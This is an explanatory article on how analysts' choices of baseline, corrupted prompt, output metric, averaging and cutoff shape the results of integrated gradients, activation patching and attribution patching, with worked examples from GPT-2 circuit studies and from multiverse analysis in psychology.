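# Analyst choices in training-free attribution: integrated gradients, activation patching and attribution patching

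## What attribution methods compute and what the analyst must choose

An attribution method scores how much each input or internal component of a neural network contributed to the network's output. For an image classifier, it might score each pixel. For a language model that finishes a sentence with a certain name, it might score the words of the sentence or the parts of the model that processed them. Engineers use these scores to debug models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, use them to find the parts that carry out a given behaviour.

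Integrated gradients, activation patching and attribution patching are widely used attribution methods. All three are training-free, meaning they fit no new parameters, so the same model, inputs and settings give the same scores. Before using any of them, an analyst must choose several settings, such as the reference input to compare against or the number to read from the output. Each setting is an analytic choice, and a complete set of these choices is a specification. Two competent analysts can pick different specifications for the same model and behaviour. Interpretability researchers disagree about how much this matters and what it means when the two sets of scores differ.

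### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Heads and MLPs read from a shared running total, the residual stream, and add their outputs back to it. An activation is any value the model computes while processing an input.

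At the end, the model produces one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. A backward pass computes gradients. The gradient for an input or activation is the rate at which a chosen output would change if that value changed slightly.

### Integrated gradients

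If an input feature is scored by its gradient, the score can be zero even when the output depends on that feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit for an output that it alone determines.

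Their remedy starts from a baseline, a reference input against which the method explains the actual input. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates the gradients along the way. The score of feature i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1.

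The scores also have a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Integrated gradients attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, lets an analyst describe attributions as shares of the output. For a chemistry network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of one prediction score, and all other pairs −3%.

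The baseline determines the total attribution divided among the features. In the one-input example, moving the baseline from 0 to 1 makes F(x) − F(x′) zero, so x gets a score of 0 although neither the network nor the input has changed. Completeness holds for every baseline, so it cannot be used to choose one.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points on the path, and the analyst must choose how many points to use. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. If the scores don't add up to F(x) − F(x′), the analyst should use more points.

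The straight-line path from baseline to input is also a choice, though few analysts revisit it. For a function that returns the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature. The Shapley-Shubik method from economics gives each feature half, because it averages over every order in which the features could switch from their baseline values to their actual ones. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that it seems "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". They favor the straight line because no other single path always gives equal scores to two features that play identical roles.

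### Activation patching on one sentence

Integrated gradients in its original form scores inputs. To score the parts inside a model, researchers more often intervene on them. Activation patching replaces one internal activation with its value from another run and measures the change in output. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

Much of the work on it uses one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The sentence "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary", because the right answer is whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names,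 places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues wanted to find which parts of the model produce this behaviour.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay the procedure out as three runs:

1. Clean run. The model reads the clean prompt, which shows the behaviour (here the sentence above), and the analyst stores the activations of every component of interest.
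2. Corrupted run. The model reads a corrupted prompt, an altered version that removes or changes the information behind the behaviour. Here it can be "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to", for which the right answer is "John". The analyst records the output.
3. Patched run. The model reads the corrupted prompt again, but at one component, say a single attention head, the analyst overwrites the activation with the value stored from the clean run. Everything later in the model then computes from the altered value.

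If the patched output swings back towards "Mary", that head carries some of the information that separates the two sentences. Putting a number on the swing requires an output metric, a single number read from the output. A common one for IOI is the logit difference (LD), the logit of the right token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Zhang and Nanda rescale the effect so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

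$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, and that patching one head raises it to −2.1. The patch has recovered 1.4 of the 7 points between the two runs, so the head's effect is 0.2. The analyst repeats the patched run for each of the 144 heads. Patching each head at each token position separately takes about 2,000 runs for this one sentence.

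The scores reflect only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts contain the same two names, and in both the next word should be a name. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that the comparison therefore reveals nothing about how the model recognises that a name should come next. The components that recognise this behave similarly in both runs, so they score near zero however much the model depends on them.

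Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, is called denoising. Noising is the reverse, copying corrupted activations into a clean run to find which ones break the behaviour. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it, and neither result implies the other. An analyst can also use ablation, which needs no second prompt because it replaces the activation with an uninformative value such as zero or an average over many inputs.

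Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching an activation by multiplying the difference between its clean and corrupted values by the gradient of the output metric with respect to that activation. It treats the model as linear between those two values, which allows it to estimate the effects for all components with a total of two forward passes and one backward pass.

### From scores to a circuit

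Researchers usually want a circuit, a small set of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour, rather than a list of scores for one sentence. To find one, they represent the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges connect one component's output to another's input. Wang and colleagues assembled their IOI circuit, which contains 26 attention heads in seven classes, largely by hand.

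Automated methods score edges instead. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so patching them one by one is slow. Most studies at this scale therefore use edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to edges, or its variant EAP-IG, which averages the gradients along a path between two inputs, as integrated gradients does.

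*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes the basic EAP method, which scores every edge on every pair of clean and corrupted prompts, averages each edge's scores over the pairs, sorts the edges by the absolute value of that mean, and keeps the top k. The analyst can do each of these steps differently.

The analyst must first choose how to average an edge's scores across prompts. An edge that pushes strongly towards the right answer on half the prompts and equally strongly away from it on the other half has a mean score of zero, so it drops out of the circuit. The same edge may rank quite differently if the analyst uses the median or takes the absolute value of each prompt's score before averaging.

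The analyst can rank components by signed score or by absolute score. Ranking by signed score discards heads that reliably push against the right answer, such as those in the IOI circuit, whereas ranking by absolute score keeps them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats two aims as legitimate: finding the components that help with a task, and finding every component that affects it. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) combines the two rankings by filling a fixed share of the circuit with the components that have the highest positive scores and choosing the rest by absolute score.

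The analyst must then choose which edges or heads to keep. Keeping the top k edges can leave some that connect to nothing, so Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search that starts at the output and works backwards, adding the strongest edges that feed into what it has already included. The analyst must also choose a cutoff, because the scores don't determine one. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, roughly 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small, that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. Zhang and Nanda, working with single heads, counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean effect. Both conventions are sensible, but others would be defensible too.

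A circuit is hard to define apart from the procedure that found it, because so many steps separate it from the model. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use "circuit" as an operational term whose meaning depends on how the analyst draws the graph, selects the edges and measures success.

The usual measure of success is faithfulness, how well a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. The analyst overwrites everything outside the circuit, for instance with corrupted activations, and compares the output metric with that of the intact model. The analyst must also choose whether to average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's metric by the full model's. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5, averaging first gives 4.5/5, or 90%, while dividing first gives the mean of 75% and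 150%, or 112.5%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that Wang and colleagues averaged first, and single this out as a choice that changes the reported faithfulness.

To compare two circuits with each other, researchers mostly use the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

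Two circuits of 10 edges that share 5 have 15 distinct edges between them, so they score only 5/15, or 0.33, even though they share half their edges. Differences in size also lower the index, so a 10-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 20-edge one scores 0.5. Two random circuits of 325 edges, each drawn from GPT-2 small's 32,491, would share about three edges and score about 0.005. An index of 0.33 therefore indicates far more overlap than chance would produce, though many edges still appear in only one of the circuits.

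### What "training-free" promises

Integrated gradients, activation patching and attribution patching compute scores from a trained model without any further training. By contrast, sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite activations as a sparse sum of learned features, and some circuit-finding methods use gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Rerunning the same attribution calculation gives the same score, apart from rounding error, so a second laboratory with the same model, prompts and settings can check a published result.

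Randomness can still enter through the inputs. The indirect object identification (IOI) sentences are drawn at random from templates, and one common way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to its embeddings. Fixing the random seed makes such a run repeatable, but a different seed would have produced different prompts or noise. Getting the same result on a rerun also doesn't show what a different baseline or metric would have given.

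Some choices affect how accurately a method approximates a quantity, while others change which quantity it measures. In integrated gradients, using more points on the path brings the sum closer to the integral. Corrupted prompts can't be ranked by accuracy in this way, because different prompts create different contrasts with the original. Swapping the names in the IOI sentence makes "John" the right answer, whereas Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. A head can matter for one of these contrasts and not for the other.

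| Choice | What the analyst decides | Integrated gradients | Activation patching | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The reference input that stands for an absence of signal | Yes | No | No; in EAP-IG the corrupted prompt takes this role |
| Corrupted prompt | What to change in the clean prompt | No | Yes, unless the replacement value is zero or a mean | Yes, with the same exception |
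| Replacement value | An activation from another run, a mean or zero; noising or denoising | No | Yes | Yes; it fixes the activation difference |
| Layer, position and unit | Which layers and token positions to score; whole layers, heads, neurons or edges | Only how to pool the scores, for example over a token's embedding | Yes | Yes |
| Output metric | Probability, logit difference or another number | Yes; it is the function F | Yes | Yes |
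| Approximation | How to stand in for an exact calculation | Number of points on the path | None | Gradient at one point, or averaged over several |
| Averaging and cut-off | How to combine prompts, rank the scores and stop | Only for summaries over many inputs or lists of top features | Yes, for a circuit | Yes, for a circuit |

Even a few choices produce many possible specifications. Miller and colleagues describe the patching side of a circuit test with six settings. The options they list give 384 combinations, not counting the choice of metric or prompt, though some combinations don't make sense. When they tabulated the settings of seven earlier papers, no two papers used identical settings. Zhang and Nanda likewise saw "little consensus" on how to carry out activation patching, and Mueller and colleagues call the metrics for evaluating circuits "largely not standardized".

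This variety would be easier to handle if papers made it visible. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a position paper, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that papers do not always report the methodological details a reader needs alongside their headline results, and that the field has no standard process for recording and comparing those details across studies. Their claim rests on practitioners' judgement rather than a count. Miller and colleagues were able to fill in their table, which suggests that a determined reader can often work out which specification a paper used, but a reader can rarely find out what the result would have been under other specifications. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, observe that researchers seldom report circuits with uncertainty estimates or stability analyses, so a reader sees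 one circuit and cannot tell how many others the same model and task could have produced.

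## Four views of what the choices mean

Two analysts can patch the same model on the same sentence with different settings and get different lists of attention heads. They may have asked different questions, one may have used a worse method, each may have reported one arbitrary result out of many, or the two lists may describe the same computation. All four explanations have serious defenders and lead to very different conclusions about how far to trust a published circuit.

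### The choice is part of the question

A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened rather than a particular alternative, so two explanations of the same event can differ and both be correct if they use different alternatives. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". An analyst can find out why it chose "Mary" rather than "John" by comparing this sentence with one in which Mary gives the book. Only the repeated name changes, so heads that detect the repetition get high scores. The analyst can find out why it chose "Mary" rather than a random name by instead replacing "Mary" with "Alice" in the first clause. John is the repeated name in both sentences, so the heads that detect the repetition behave alike and score near zero, while heads that carry the identity of the other name still score highly.

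Heimersheim and Nanda treat this selectivity as the main advantage of patching over ablation. When a model reads "The Colosseum is in", its activations represent several facts, including that the sentence is in English, concerns a certain landmark, and is about a location. Setting an activation to zero disturbs whichever of these facts the model uses. Patching lets the analyst change one fact and hold the rest fixed. The analyst can patch in activations from an Italian version of the sentence to find where the model stores the language, or from "The Louvre is in" to find where it handles the landmark. If both experiments gave the same scores, the analyst would have reason to distrust the method.

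The output metric also partly determines the question being asked. A component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally has no effect on the difference between them, but it does increase the probability of "Mary".

Geoscientists have made the same argument about baselines. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, start with a model that simply multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It seems obvious that feature i contributes w_i x_i, but this assumes a comparison with an input of all zeros. In general the contribution is

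$$w_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)$$

where x̂ is the baseline. Suppose the output is 2a + b, with a = 3 and b = 10. Against a baseline of zero, a contributes 6 and b contributes 10. Against a baseline of a = 0 and b = 10, a still contributes 6 but b contributes nothing. This model hides nothing and the calculation approximates nothing, so the dependence on the baseline comes from the task of attribution itself. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that attribution without a baseline is an ill-defined task. With a network that estimates global temperature from a map, a scientist could ask which regions explain the estimate as opposed to 0°C, or as opposed to the late nineteenth century. These are different questions, and both are reasonable.

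*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because "it states the question being asked". An analyst who doesn't choose a baseline still uses one implicitly. For example, multiplying each input by its gradient in effect compares the input with zero, even though the method appears to need no baseline. If the analyst has first rescaled the data so that each variable averages zero, the comparison is with the average input, so a routine preprocessing step has changed the question.

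Higgs and colleagues also tested this idea on a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection with known equations. For each family of attribution methods, they built a physical reference by replacing the network's gradients in the method's formula with derivatives of the true equations. Each family agreed best with its own reference. The researchers take this to show that the families address distinct questions rather than approximate one true explanation. Some of this agreement is built in, because the references reuse the methods' own formulas. The result shows that the formulas measure different quantities, but it doesn't show which quantity a reader wants.

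If the choice is part of the question, scores that change with it are not a problem. The analyst should state the contrast and compare only results that use the same one. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that when two methods are run with different baselines, their results can seem to conflict when they are answers to different questions.

### Some choices are better than others

Even when two analysts have the same question in mind, one may choose a worse way to answer it. To find where a model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, an analyst can corrupt the prompt by replacing the tower with the Colosseum or by adding random noise to the embeddings of the tower's name. Zhang and Nanda favour replacement because it leaves an ordinary sentence of the kind the model handles well. Noise gives the model's layers off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in training, and may break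 the model's normal mechanisms. If it does, the score for restoring a component reflects both its role in recalling the fact and its role in repairing the damage. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence for such damage tentative, but their argument is a reason to prefer replacement before seeing any scores.

A similar argument supports the logit difference. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so a component can easily shift the logit difference by a fixed amount, whatever the others contribute. The same shift may change a probability a lot or hardly at all, depending on its starting value. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore consider logits closer to the way a transformer works. They advise analysts to compute several metrics and, where these disagree, to trust the logit difference most.

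Some baselines can also be better than others. The atmosphere may never be in its average state, and a network trained on realistic states may behave oddly when given that average as input. Higgs and colleagues want analysts to derive the baseline from the scientific question and report it with every attribution. Mamalakis and colleagues argue for multiple baselines only in regression, where a network predicts a quantity. In classification, they think a single baseline that carries no signal should suffice, because the classes already provide the contrast.

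In one view, a wide spread of results is a sign of immature methods, and researchers should find the poor options, stop using them and agree on good defaults. The case for this view is clearest for approximations. Attribution patching is meant to match activation patching, so any gap between the two is error. An analyst can check the gap by running activation patching on some components, and can often reduce it by averaging gradients over several points.

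### The choices are analytic flexibility

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about their own data. They usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests on pure noise therefore has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Tests on a single data set overlap, which usually lowers the figure, but a reader who sees only the successful test can't tell how many others the researcher tried. In 2011 Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn argued that this kind of undisclosed flexibility lets researchers present almost anything as significant. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applies their argument to circuits.

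In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen et al. (2016) proposed a remedy. A multiverse analysis has four steps:

1. List the arbitrary choices involved in preparing the data, and the reasonable options for each.
2. Form every combination of options and drop those that are inconsistent.
3. Run the same statistical analysis on every resulting data set.
4. Show the whole distribution of results, and which choices move them.

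Steegen et al. reanalyzed a 2013 paper on fertility and religiosity under many combinations of analyst choices. The paper had reported that at the fertile point of their menstrual cycle, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious. The analysis required choices such as which days counted as fertile and whether a woman dating one partner counted as single. Steegen et al. took alternative options from the original researchers' other papers where they could. For the paper's first study, only 7 of 120 combinations gave a significant result, about the share that chance would produce. For the second study, 88 of 210 did, and much of the variation depended on how the analyst classified women who were dating.

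Many psychologists now preregister their studies by publishing their analysis plan before collecting data. This prevents them from choosing an analysis after seeing its result. But readers still learn the result of only one combination of choices, and cannot tell whether another would have reversed it.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed a related method. The researcher lists all reasonable specifications, meaning those that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another. The researcher then runs them all and plots the estimates from lowest to highest, marking the choices behind each estimate below it. Finally, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the data to remove any real effect, recomputes the curve each time, and checks whether the original curve stands out from the shuffled ones.

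One of their examples was a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Critics had published four replies disputing the original analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 specifications. Most showed an effect in the predicted direction, but it was significant in only 37. Almost any change to an arbitrary choice made the effect insignificant, so readers could judge the claim without first deciding which side had the better analysis.

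For circuits, Méloux and colleagues supply the statistical reasoning. They treat the importance of an edge e as an average over prompt pairs:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x_{\text{corr}})\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}})\big]$$

Here S is the effect of patching the edge for one clean prompt x and one corrupted prompt x_corr, and 𝒟 is the distribution of these pairs. Researchers have a finite sample of pairs, so they can only estimate the average. They then apply a selection rule to the estimates to get a circuit, and an edge that is narrowly included with one sample may be excluded with another. Scientists who estimate an average from a sample normally report its uncertainty, and Méloux and colleagues want circuit researchers to do the same.

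Mahale's argument is practical. An audit is worth commissioning because a second auditor would reach the same conclusion. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that covers, among other things, the system's general logic. Suppose a provider includes a circuit in that documentation, but a second competent analyst using the same tool with other defensible settings would have filed an incompatible one. The filing then depends as much on the first analyst's settings as on the system. Mahale proposes that providers declare the range of defensible settings and report how much of that range supports their claim, which wouldn't require regulators to decide which settings are right.

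Mahale borrows the first two steps of the specification curve but not its significance test, because a designed grid of settings isn't an independent sample. Mahale uses circuits made of randomly chosen edges as a benchmark.

### Circuits vary while the computation stays the same

Low overlap between two circuits is worrying only if different circuits describe different mechanisms. Suppose a model has two heads that copy the right name to the output, and either would be enough. An algorithm that searches for a small circuit keeps one and drops the other, and which one it keeps may depend on slight differences between prompts. Two circuits found this way can contain different heads, but both describe copying a name. Real models have this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda note that in indirect object identification, backup heads start to copy the name when an analyst disables a head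 that normally does so.

Makou and colleagues argue that discovery algorithms may sample from an equivalence class, a set of circuits that have different parts but compute the same thing. They compare this with degeneracy in biology, where different structures can perform the same function. Researchers who find different circuits for different kinds of input may conclude that the model has specialised parts for each kind. If each circuit works just as well on the other inputs, Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference "phantom specialization". The Jaccard index can't detect it because it compares the circuits' parts, not what they do, so a researcher has to run each circuit on the inputs that produced the others.

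In their main experiment, Makou and colleagues varied how common the words in the prompts were while holding the task fixed. Claiming that circuits found with different ablations or metrics are equally interchangeable goes beyond this experiment. If they are, much of the spread between specifications is harmless.

### Which views are compatible

A researcher can hold several of these views at once, because they may be true of different choices. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) make this point about psychology in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*. They argue that researchers should ask whether the options for a choice are equivalent before treating it as arbitrary. One option may measure the same thing better than another, or the two may measure different effects. They quote Simonsohn and colleagues, who said that analyses that control for different variables are "different answers to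 different questions". Where nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend a multiverse analysis only as exploration.

Attribution methods involve all of these cases. Patching with different corrupted prompts measures different effects. Using more points on the path of integrated gradients only makes the estimate more accurate. Two random samples of prompts from the same templates are equivalent, so any difference between the circuits found with them is noise. The choice between replacing an activation with zero and replacing it with its average is harder to classify. Heimersheim and Nanda call the average only slightly more principled.

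Misclassifying a choice can make an analysis misleading. If there are five choices with two options each, and one option is better every time, only one of the 32 combinations is fully justified. Del Giudice and Gangestad warn that a multiverse analysis can then hide a sound result among poor ones while appearing exhaustive. Mahale took every setting from a published implementation, which shows that researchers use those settings but not that they are a good way to answer the question. Steegen et al., by contrast, accept that listing reasonable options is subjective but consider presenting a single combination much more misleading.

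Researchers who stress flexibility also accept that better methods would help. Steegen et al. write that a wide spread reveals "a gaping hole in theory or in measurement", and they want researchers to "deflate the multiverse" with more precise theories and measures. Méloux and colleagues agree that some instability may come from reducible error, and add that a stable "functional core" may lie beneath the changing edges. Makou and colleagues, for their part, agree that no one should treat a single discovered circuit as the unique mechanism.

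### Where they disagree

The sharpest conflict is over whether analysts who choose different defensible settings are asking different questions or asking the same question badly. Someone who says the questions differ should be able to state each one in advance and predict which components will score differently. That is easy for the choice between "John" and a random name, but harder for the choice between the mean and the median over prompts. Méloux and colleagues grant that adding more noise to a prompt also changes the question, from the effect of small deviations to the effect of large ones. But papers that present "the circuit" for a task seldom say that it is for deviations of a certain size.

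Researchers also disagree about how large the spread is, and the answer depends on the claim. Changing the metric might reorder hundreds of weak edges and still leave the strongest head in first place. That would invalidate a claim about the full circuit but not one about that head. A low Jaccard index therefore doesn't by itself show that a paper's conclusion would change, and Mahale measures changes in written claims separately from changes in edges.

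A third dispute is whether the spread is functional, meaning that the circuits compute different things. Equal accuracy doesn't settle this, because two circuits can each get 60% of prompts right while succeeding on different prompts. Mahale reports that circuits from different specifications fail to agree prompt by prompt, which is evidence against treating them as interchangeable. Even interchangeable circuits can support contradictory claims about where a behaviour arises. If one points to the early layers and the other to the late layers, a document that names the early layers as the source is unreliable, however well both circuits perform.

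Finally, researchers disagree about whether common standards would remove the spread. Standards should work well if poor methods cause most of it. If the choices are arbitrary, laboratories would agree only because the standard had them all make the same choice, an objection Steegen et al. raise to preregistration. Mahale adds that after one choice is fixed, the others can still change the result. If results from different settings answer different questions, a single standard would leave most of those questions unanswered. And if many circuits describe the same computation equally well, a standard procedure might keep returning the same one and make it look unique.

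## The baseline input in integrated gradients

For a small function, the integrated gradients calculation fits on one line. This makes it a good place to test whether analysts with different settings are asking different questions or asking one question badly. Suppose a shop's revenue F is its price x₁ times its number of sales x₂, and the shop sells 3 items at $2 each, so the output is 6. The gradient for the price is the number of sales, which averages (3 + b)/2 along the straight path from a baseline (a, b) to the input (2, 3). Multiplying this by the distance the price moves gives the price's score. The score for sales follows in the same way:

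$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (2-a)\,\frac{3+b}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (3-b)\,\frac{2+a}{2}$$

| Baseline (price, sales) | Output at baseline | Total to divide | Score for price | Score for sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

All four baselines have an output of zero and all four pairs of scores add up to 6, yet the price's share of the credit ranges from none to all. Other baselines can push the scores outside that range. With the baseline (6, 0), for example, the price scores −6 and sales score 12. The baseline's output therefore determines the sum of the scores, but not how that sum is divided between price and sales.

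Each row is correct for its own comparison. If the shop also charged $2 last month but sold nothing, the right baseline for explaining the change since then is (2, 0), and using (0, 0) would be a mistake. The whole change is attributed to sales because the price stayed the same. An analyst who only wants to know how much price and sales "matter" hasn't specified a comparison, so there is no basis for preferring one row over the others.

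Choosing a baseline is harder when features interact. In the weighted sum that Mamalakis and colleagues used, changing one feature's baseline value altered only that feature's score. Here, raising the price's baseline from 0 to 2 doubles the score for sales, even though the baseline for sales stays at 0, because the value of a sale depends on the price. A poor baseline for one feature therefore also distorts the other's score. Image classifiers and language models contain many such interactions.

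Sundararajan and colleagues gave two rules for choosing a baseline. First, the network's output at the baseline should be close to zero, so that an analyst can read the scores as shares of the output. Second, the baseline should carry no signal. They added the second rule because misleading inputs can pass the first. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" is zero. With that photograph as the baseline, the scores for a picture of an elephant would partly reflect the altered photograph. The first rule is easy to check, but many inputs satisfy it, so the choice of baseline depends mostly on the second rule, which has no agreed formula.

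### Features that match the baseline

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black picture as the baseline. The formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its difference from the baseline, so a black pixel scores exactly zero however much the network relies on it. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) demonstrated this in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. When the image classifier Inception V4 correctly identified a killer whale, the black parts of the whale received no attribution. A baseline of another colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour.

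The same thing can happen outside images. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a network that predicts medical risk from measurements including blood sugar. A patient with zero blood sugar would be dying, and the network might rightly predict an extreme risk. With the usual all-zeros baseline, blood sugar would still receive an attribution of zero.

One defence of giving black pixels a score of zero against a black baseline is that an explanation shouldn't credit absent features. This defence works when the baseline value means absence. Black nearly does in a photograph of a lamp at night, but on a killer whale it is part of the animal's markings. The zero score is correct if the question is "why a killer whale rather than a black picture?", but few users of the method want to know that.

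Sturmfels and colleagues examined several alternatives to a single-colour baseline. The average image is another common choice, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) includes it in a survey of such methods.

| Baseline | What replaces each pixel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | That colour, often black | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| Average image | The pixel's average over a data set | Pixels at their average value score zero |
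| Maximum distance | The allowed value farthest from the pixel's own | The baseline resembles a negative, so it still shows the object |
| Blurred image | A weighted average of nearby pixels | Pixels that resemble their neighbours score low |
| Uniform noise | A random value | Some pixels match their replacement by chance and score close to zero |
| Gaussian noise | The pixel's own value plus random noise | The same, and it treats neighbouring pixels as unrelated |
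| Training data | The same pixel in another real image | The analyst has to choose which images to draw from |

The maximum-distance baseline removes the blind spot because no pixel can match it. But this baseline depends on the image and contains a lot of information about it, so it no longer represents missing information. Blurring the image removes detail in a way that people find natural, but it leaves smooth areas almost unchanged. If a network recognised a whale by its large smooth flank, integrated gradients with a blurred baseline would highlight the outline instead.

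### Averaging over many baselines

With a random baseline, the blind spots fall in different places for each draw. Averaging over many draws therefore removes most of them. Erion and colleagues, whose work Sturmfels and colleagues build on, call the resulting method expected gradients:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

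Here D is a distribution of baselines, and α is a random position on the path. To estimate the average, the analyst repeatedly draws a baseline and a position, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it by the difference between the input and that baseline. The scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baselines.

Averaging also treats a missing pixel as one whose value is uncertain, rather than as black. A viewer who can't see a pixel still knows roughly which values it could have had, and D represents that knowledge. Sturmfels and colleagues favour drawing from the training data because it adds no assumption about how pixels vary. Independent noise in each pixel assumes that pixels vary independently, although neighbouring pixels in real photographs are usually similar. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that this assumption explains why SmoothGrad,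 an older method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, produces such smooth maps. If so, some of the smoothness comes from the noise the analyst added rather than from the network.

Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients converges more slowly than integrated gradients with the same number of samples, because it has to average over baselines as well as positions along the path. Its scores also depend on a random seed.

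Sturmfels and colleagues themselves ask whether they have "simply postponed the problem", since the analyst now has to choose D. In the shop example, this choice changes the scores. If D contains (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) equally often, the price scores 1.5 and sales score 4.5. If D contains (2, 0) and (0, 3) equally often, each feature scores 3. The single baseline (0, 0) gives the same scores, but here they are averages, and an analyst who reports only the averages hides the fact that (2, 0) gives all the credit to sales and (0, 3) gives it all to the price.

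Using a distribution of baselines often makes it easier to state the question being asked. Drawing baselines from the whole training set explains a prediction relative to the network's average prediction. Drawing them only from pictures of other whales explains why the network chose a killer whale rather than another kind. Physicists look for rare events among common background events, so they can use the background events as baselines. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) cites work in particle physics in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zero.

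### The path and the number of steps

Changing the path can affect the scores as much as changing the baseline. If the shop starts at (0, 0) and the price rises first, revenue stays at zero because there are no sales yet. The price therefore gets no credit, and sales get all 6 when they rise. If sales rise first, the price gets all 6. The straight path raises both together and gives each 3.

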